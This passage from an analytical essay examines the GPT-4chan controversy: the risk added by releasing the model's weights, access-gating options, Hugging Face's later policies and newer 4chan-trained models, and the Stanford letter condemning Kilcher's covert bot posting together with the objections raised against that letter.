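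Existing defences include logins, posting limits, moderators and software that flags abusive language. They work about equally well against a bot and a person, and many would catch GPT-4chan's crude output on a mainstream site. They are weakest on loosely moderated boards, where readers already see such posts.

The evidence of added risk is thin. Neither Kurenkov nor the other critics pointed to a case in which someone else had used the released model in an attack. What it saved an attacker can be estimated roughly. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. GPT-J has six billion weights. If the average post is 40 tokens long, which is a guess, one pass through the dataset's 134.5 million posts takes

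$$6 \times (6 \times 10^{9}) \times (134.5 \times 10^{6} \times 40) \approx 1.9 \times 10^{20}$$

operations. An Nvidia A100, a common training chip at the time, manages perhaps $1.2 \times 10^{14}$ a second in practice, so the job needs about 450 hours on one chip. At the $1.80 an hour that Kapoor and colleagues give as the rental price in early 2024, that comes to about $800. A troll who cared less about a faithful imitation could use a tenth of the posts and pay $80. The money is a minor obstacle. Kurenkov's point about skill is stronger, because a person who can run a downloaded model may well be unable to fine-tune one, and would probably give up.

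Defending against the new risk is fairly easy, and the release helps slightly because a site with the weights can run Kilcher's proposed detector. The detector should work particularly well on text generated by GPT-4chan, at least until someone fine-tunes the model further. It won't help on boards that don't moderate, because they won't install it.

The largest uncertainty is who downloaded the model and what they did with it. Kapoor and colleagues write that open models are distinctive partly because their use isn't monitored and they can't be withdrawn. Someone could have used GPT-4chan in private messages or on a small forum without anyone connecting the abuse to Kilcher.

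GPT-4chan probably added a small risk compared with the tools that already existed, mostly by giving a finished product to people who could not have made one. Kilcher was right that his critics tended to skip this comparison. But Kapoor and colleagues also allow other baselines, including a more restricted release, and his decision is harder to defend against that one. He could have given the weights only to people who asked for them, which would have removed most of the risk with very little loss to researchers.

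Arguing from marginal risk also has a more general problem, because a long series of releases can add up to a serious risk even if each adds almost nothing. GPT-J was part of the baseline only because EleutherAI had released it a year earlier, and GPT-4chan then became part of the baseline for the next model of its kind. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also points out that a comparison made on the day of release does not show what people will later do by fine-tuning the model. GPT-J is an example, since GPT-4chan was made by fine-tuning it. The framework still recommends comparing releases with existing tools, but notes that most evaluations fail to do so systematically.

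### Access on request

In The Gradient, Kurenkov argued that before publishing a model, its maker should consider what other people may do with it as well as its immediate effects. He also recommended writing model cards and credited Kilcher for one that openly stated the model's tendency toward hate speech. His most practical suggestion was that makers of potentially harmful models should ask users to fill out a form or send an email.

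Kilcher could have controlled access to the weights without Hugging Face's gate by asking researchers to contact him, as he already did for the logs of the bots' conversations. There was plenty of precedent for limiting a release. People had to agree to terms of access to use ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled pictures, and OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it worried about misuse. In the KCramer thread, Oakden-Rayner offered a stricter model from medicine. Researchers who want sensitive patient data often have to describe their project and sign an agreement, and for MIMIC, a well-known hospital dataset, they must first pass a course in research ethics.

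ToxiGen is the closest comparison because it also used a language model to produce hateful text. According to The Gradient, ToxiGen asked people to state their intentions in a form before getting the dataset and did not release a model trained to generate hate speech. It did publish its method, so a capable reader could have built a similar generator. An unskilled person, though, could get only a fixed set of sentences, which is useful for training a detector but can't answer people in a forum.

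Kilcher said he released the weights openly so that others could reproduce his results. *Automated Trolling* reports the objection that he could have made his point about the TruthfulQA test without releasing the model. He could have announced the scores, but anyone checking them would have needed the weights or a retrained copy. Public weights also have scientific value. Kapoor and colleagues mention researchers who simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech, and can't use closed models because the safety filters suppress it. Emailing the weights to these researchers and to anyone checking the scores would have served both purposes.

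Applicants can lie on an access form, and approved users can leak the files. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's 2023 LLaMA release as evidence that restrictions on users are hard to enforce. Hugging Face seems to have blocked GPT-4chan altogether because no gate could guarantee honest use, but a gate can be worthwhile without that guarantee. A form asking for a name and a purpose would have turned away many of the people who wanted to generate hate speech for casual amusement, and a ready-made model makes the most difference to them. It would have stopped few determined attackers, who could have trained their own model.

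### Hugging Face's later rules and newer 4chan models

Hugging Face expanded its rules after the GPT-4chan controversy. Gorwa and Veale found that its August 2022 policy regulated comments and discussions but left models to public feedback, without specifying the standard they had to meet. A June 2023 revision applied one list of restricted content to everything on the site, including content that promotes discrimination or hate speech. Hugging Face also told users that staff would consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it. GPT-4chan would do badly on all three. By late 2023, gating was an ordinary option that let uploaders require people to accept a licence and share their contact details before downloading a model.

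The company's removals have been harder to predict. In 2022 and 2023 it took down models related to Xi Jinping, including one that apparently made a synthetic version of his voice sing. Staff justified that removal by citing a ban on religious and political uses in the licence of software behind the model. Hugging Face first redacted the takedown request, then said it had come from the rightsholder. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether there had been official pressure, and noted that many countries would treat such a model as legitimate satire. GitHub, a site for sharing software, had received similar requests from the Chinese authorities in 2021 and apparently refused to remove the projects worldwide.

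New models trained on 4chan have since appeared on Hugging Face. In early 2025 a user called v2ray announced two of them in *GPT4chan Series Release*. They have eight and 24 billion weights and are built on newer models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Most of the training posts date from 2023, and v2ray left out /pol/. v2ray's stated reasons were that 4chan contains coherent replies, that it is fun to talk to an imitation of the site, and that researchers can study the site by questioning the model. v2ray told users to use the models only for research and to moderate the output before posting it online. But the smaller model's page, *GPT4chan-8B*, lists an MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

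v2ray left out /pol/, the most notorious source of hate speech, and did not announce the models with a covert experiment on strangers, which may explain why they did not provoke the reaction that GPT-4chan did. Trolls can now start from v2ray's models, which are larger than the one Hugging Face blocked, so GPT-4chan probably adds almost no risk today. Hugging Face still listed GPT-4chan on Kilcher's profile in November 2026.

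A more ambitious successor is Assistant_Pepe, by the user SicariusSicariiStuff. The version with 70 billion weights, which Featherless' *Assistant_Pepe_70B* (2026) dates to March 23, 2026, is a modified version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Its maker presents it as a general assistant that tends to mock and is almost uncensored. The model card, *Assistant_Pepe_70B* (2026), reports first place among models of its size on UGI, a benchmark that also rewards a lack of censorship. The maker reports a score of 35.25 on the benchmark's intelligence measure, against 30.87 for Meta's own assistant version of Llama 3.1, and suggests that training on 4chan text may partly explain the difference. The card includes no comparison with a model trained in the same way without that text, so the gain could equally come from the rest of the training data or from the fine-tuning method.

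## The condemnation letter and the objections to it

By mid-June 2022, Kilcher's bots had stopped posting and Hugging Face had blocked his model. On June 21, Percy Liang and Rob Reich, a computer scientist and a political philosopher at Stanford, circulated a letter titled "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan" and invited others to sign it.

Liang and Reich wrote that large language models could do serious harm and that the AI community has no norms for developing and deploying them responsibly. They argued that its members must still condemn clearly irresponsible practices, including Kilcher's deployment, because he had posted more than 30,000 imitations of hateful comments without disclosing that a bot wrote them. They allowed that someone could have good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as detecting or understanding it, but wrote that the decision to deploy this bot "does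 not meet any test of reasonableness". They concluded that Kilcher's actions deserved censure and that he was undermining the responsible practice of AI science.

Liang and Reich did not say which tests they had in mind, and they claimed more than they needed to. Covert posting had some purpose because it can show whether people mistake a bot for a person, though a study of volunteers could have answered much of the same question. They also mentioned the board's links to white-supremacist violence, including the shooting in Buffalo, New York, a month earlier. Those links make it worse to add hateful posts to /pol/, but the letter contains no evidence that the bots made violence more likely.

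Liang and Reich had some reason to hold Kilcher to the standards of the field, because he had advertised a benchmark result and offered his logs to researchers. The charge of undermining science would be harder to apply if the project was only a prank, as he said in his defence, since someone who is only joking isn't practising science.

### The meaning of "deployment"

The signatories neither condemned nor approved of the model's creation, although AI Business reported that they condemned it. On the day he published the letter, Liang tweeted that there are "legitimate and scientifically valuable reasons" to train a model on toxic text, but that the deployment of GPT-4chan lacked them. In *Automated Trolling*, Annette Vee described the letter as a censure of the model's release.

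The text fits a narrower reading, in which "deployment" means the bots. Liang and Reich described the posts in detail and condemned the decision to "deploy this bot", but did not mention Hugging Face, the weights or the downloads. The word "release" occurs only once, where they quote the prank defence. Five weeks earlier, in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*, Liang, Bommasani, Reich and a fourth colleague (2022) had used "release" to mean giving outside researchers access to a model, its code or its data, and had set deployment to users aside as a separate matter.

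Perhaps Liang and Reich said little about the weights because Hugging Face had blocked access to them two weeks earlier. Still, Oakden-Rayner had said her main concern was that anyone could freely use the model, according to a copy of The Verge's report in the AI Incident Database, and the letter passes over this. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many researchers condemned the covert posting, but they don't show that the same people opposed publishing the weights.

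### The signatories

The letter had 360 signatories by July 5, 2022. The first 41 names are in alphabetical order and the rest are not, so Liang and Reich had probably gathered those 41 before publishing the letter. The first 41 include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and senior figures at Meta and the AI company Cohere. Later signatories include the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, OpenAI's head of policy research, a hospital bioethicist, several undergraduates and a schoolteacher. Andrey Kurenkov and Roman Ring, who had already criticised Kilcher in public, also signed.

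Antonis Papasavva and Savvas Zannettou, two of the researchers who had collected and published the posts that Kilcher used, also signed. They had spent years reading /pol/ and wanted other people to work with its text, so distaste for the material is unlikely to explain their signatures. But the list of signatories doesn't show what share of the field agreed, because researchers who disagreed had no opposing letter to sign.

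### Censure without agreed norms

If the field had no norms, it seems unfair to censure Kilcher for breaking them. Nobody can obey a rule that doesn't exist yet, which is why people object to laws that punish acts committed before the law was passed.

The objection is weak when applied to the bots, because the duty not to deceive people is much older than AI. Vee pointed out that the deception broke standard guidelines that universities apply to research on people. Those guidelines didn't bind Kilcher, but he could have seen without a new theory of responsible AI that people might object to being tricked into arguing with a machine. He also warned in his model card against using the model in the real world without strict limits.

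Vee's view that the release violated the same guidelines is harder to accept. Ethics boards mainly protect the people whom researchers study, and publishing a file of weights doesn't involve any participants. In 2022 the rules for releasing models were unsettled, though people had been discussing them for years. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on GPT-2, describes work on norms for responsible publication with the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and nonprofits. Some members were already trying out ideas such as staged release and internal review. Yet *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), which appeared 17 months after the letter, still called on industry and standards bodies to work out when developers should release the parts of a model. Liang and Reich censured Kilcher for the bots, where he had fair warning.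 He could reasonably have complained if they had censured him for breaking an established rule about weights.

### One researcher and hundreds of critics

Dustin Tran, a senior research scientist at Google Brain, opposed the model's "unrestricted deployment" but also rejected the letter. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* quotes him saying that a letter condemning a single independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour", and that there must be "more civil and actionable approaches". The word "unrestricted" suggests he meant open access to the model, which the letter hardly covers.

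Tran's complaint has considerable merit. The bots had been off for weeks, and Liang and Reich did not ask Kilcher for an apology or propose a rule for the next person with a similar idea. Some of the signatories help decide who gets hired and which papers conferences accept, while Kilcher worked at a small start-up and had no university to defend him. The letter also risked rewarding him with more attention. Kurenkov had warned in The Gradient that criticising someone does little good if they expected or even wanted the controversy. He also hoped that his essay would not lead to further attacks on Kilcher on Twitter, but he still signed the letter.

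Kilcher was able to defend himself, though. His video had 143,000 views when Kurenkov wrote about it, far more than most replies to it were likely to get. People had also tried milder approaches. Oakden-Rayner had published recommendations, and Kurenkov had asked Kilcher whether he foresaw any good use for the model. Kilcher objected to the model being described as "explicitly designed to produce harmful content", demanded a concrete instance of harm, and tweeted that "AI Ethics people" were just mad that he had "Rick rolled" them, a reference to an old internet prank. He does not seem to have replied publicly to the letter itself.

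Liang addressed his tweet to AI researchers, so he presumably wanted to tell the field where the limits were, whatever Kilcher thought. For that purpose, Tran was right to criticize the letter for not being "actionable". One sentence asking people to label their bots would have given readers a rule to follow.

### The "AI community" and shared blame

Liang and Reich wrote as "we, the AI community", but Vee asked whether such a community exists. AI research used to happen almost entirely inside elite institutions, she wrote, but free models, datasets and courses have ended their monopoly. She saw the letter as a few hundred credentialed researchers addressing thousands, perhaps millions, of enthusiasts who had never agreed to their standards. Her argument raises the question of who gets to write the guidelines for AI research and run its reviews if anyone can do it.

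Her description of the signatories is slightly too narrow, given the undergraduates and the schoolteacher, but the problem she raises is real. A professional body can make rules for its members, and expel those who break them, because they have joined it. Nobody joins "the AI community", and Liang and Reich could not expel Kilcher from it. That matters much less if the letter was a moral criticism than if it was an attempt to govern, because you don't need to share someone's profession to object when he deceives people.

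Vee also asked whether the people who made Kilcher's tools deserve censure, including the anonymous posters on 4chan, the researchers who collected their posts, OpenAI and Hugging Face. She did not name EleutherAI, which built GPT-J and gave it away, though it is a more obvious candidate than OpenAI. In a tweet that Vee cites, Kathryn Cramer argued that Kilcher used GPT-J as a workaround because OpenAI would have banned him for trying this with GPT-3. Cramer was guessing at his motive, since GPT-J was also the natural choice for anyone who wanted a model to keep. But she was right that a company can cut off a customer who uses a model through its servers, while EleutherAI had no way to stop Kilcher once he had the weights.

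The toolmakers bear little of the blame for the bots. None of them chose to post on /pol/, wrote the posting software or decided to hide that the author was a machine. GPT-J and the dataset also had many harmless uses. The toolmakers' position is closer to Kilcher's on the release of the model, because they too gave strangers something that could be misused. Papasavva and Zannettou could condemn the bots without contradicting their own decision to publish the data. If they had condemned the release of the weights, they would have had to explain why publishing 134.5 million real posts was different.

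### Free inquiry and the cost of speaking

Even before the letter, some people feared that critics would silence independent researchers. The Gradient reproduces tweets in which one anonymous user hoped that "the safety people" would not bully them, another person wrote that training such models must be acceptable for academic purposes, and a third was glad that Kilcher had started a conversation that needed to happen.

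The worry deserves to be taken seriously because universities and companies avoid projects that might embarrass them, so some awkward discoveries will come only from outsiders. An amateur who sees hundreds of prominent researchers condemn someone like him may drop a harmless project, and nobody would hear about it.

But Liang and Reich criticised what Kilcher did to people on a forum, and expressly allowed for research on toxic text. They did not ask anyone to take down his videos, reject his papers or dismiss him. Hugging Face blocked the model before the letter appeared.

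Gene editing is an example of a field with a real restriction. According to The Bulwark's *How AI Is Being Transformed by ‘Foundation Models’*, scientists agreed early on that nobody should experiment on human embryos. Journals agreed not to publish violators' work, and scientific bodies promised to keep violators out of conferences. He Jiankui, who later created gene-edited babies, lost his job and went to prison. Penalties that severe need a clear rule announced in advance, while a critical letter needs less.

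Reich used the same case in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025), a talk about government AI safety institutes. He challenged people to name an AI developer who had suffered professionally for breaking a widely understood norm without breaking the law. "I'm waiting for an answer to that question," he said. He had co-written the letter less than three years before, so he evidently did not think it had hurt Kilcher's career much.

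Kilcher's later career supports that. He led the development of OpenAssistant, an open-source alternative to ChatGPT, and in November 2023, when he appeared on the Super Data Science podcast, he was still chief technology officer of the start-up DeepJudge. The host said he had more than 230,000 YouTube subscribers and called him one of the "huge names" in the field. The letter did not silence him, but we can't tell from his success whether it discouraged people with smaller followings.

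The best-documented harm from speaking out was to Oakden-Rayner, who received transphobic and otherwise hateful messages after she objected to the project. On June 9 she posted a selection of them to show what can happen to people who speak out against unethical behaviour in AI. Kilcher condemned the abuse. He had mocked "AI Ethics people" two days earlier, but mocking critics is very different from abusing them, and he isn't responsible for every stranger who took his side. Still, anyone worried about open debate should consider both her experience and the letter's possible effect on independent researchers. Her experience is also a reason for the mass letter that Tran disliked, since people who want to punish a critic can't easily single out one name among 360.

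### The review board proposed in May 2022

In May, Liang and Reich had already proposed a way to fill the gap in norms that they complained of in their letter. With Rishi Bommasani and Kathleen Creel, they suggested a review board for foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. They thought it dangerous for each developer to decide alone what to release, because a single careless release could harm everyone. But they also wanted outside researchers to get more access, since no developer can foresee every problem with its own model.

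The board would have worked as follows:

1. A developer announces which models are available and which research on them it considers most important.
2. A researcher submits a proposal of two or three pages, stating the goals of the work, the kind of access it needs and a plan for managing ethical and security risks.
3. At least three board members, including the developer, review the proposal and may question the researcher.
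4. The board recommends approving, rejecting or deferring it, and the developer makes the final decision.
5. If the developer approves, it gives the researcher the access.

A developer could ignore the recommendation, but everyone would be able to see that it had. The board would include people from universities, companies and civil society, and developers would not dominate it. Liang and colleagues expected norms to develop from many decisions about a particular researcher, purpose and model, much as judges build up law case by case. They did not want to write general rules first.

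The proposal would have helped with the release of GPT-4chan's weights. Kilcher could have invited applications for access, and someone building a hate-speech detector could easily have justified theirs. The proposal would have done little about the bots, because it didn't cover deployment to users. The board could have questioned his plans only if he had needed its approval to get GPT-J, which anyone could download.

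The board does not seem to have been created by the end of 2026. *Percy Liang on the Center for Research on Foundation Models*, an article from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, already presents the proposal alongside another priority for Liang's centre, building benchmarks. The centre later created *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which measures how much developers disclose about their models. The index has an advisory board, whose members include the economist Daron Acemoglu, but that board doesn't review releases. Stanford HAI describes its job as guiding the index. In December 2025, Liang, Bommasani and two colleagues reported that transparency in the industry was declining.

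A state working group produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), with Bommasani as first author and Liang among the contributors. Reich spent most of 2024 at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In his 2025 talk he still called AI an "immature discipline" with far fewer professional norms than medicine or law. He advised people who wanted to change that to seek election to the boards of NeurIPS and ICML, the big conferences where researchers make their reputations.

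The proposal probably failed because it lacked incentives, which Liang and colleagues had identified as essential. A developer that wanted to share its model could publish it, and a secretive one had little reason to let outsiders comment on its refusals. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), an earlier Stanford report, had predicted that norms would have to be built into institutions such as funders, conferences and model repositories. Of these, the repository was the one that acted on models like GPT-4chan. Individuals such as v2ray still decide whether to publish a model trained on 4chan, and Hugging Face decides whether to host it.
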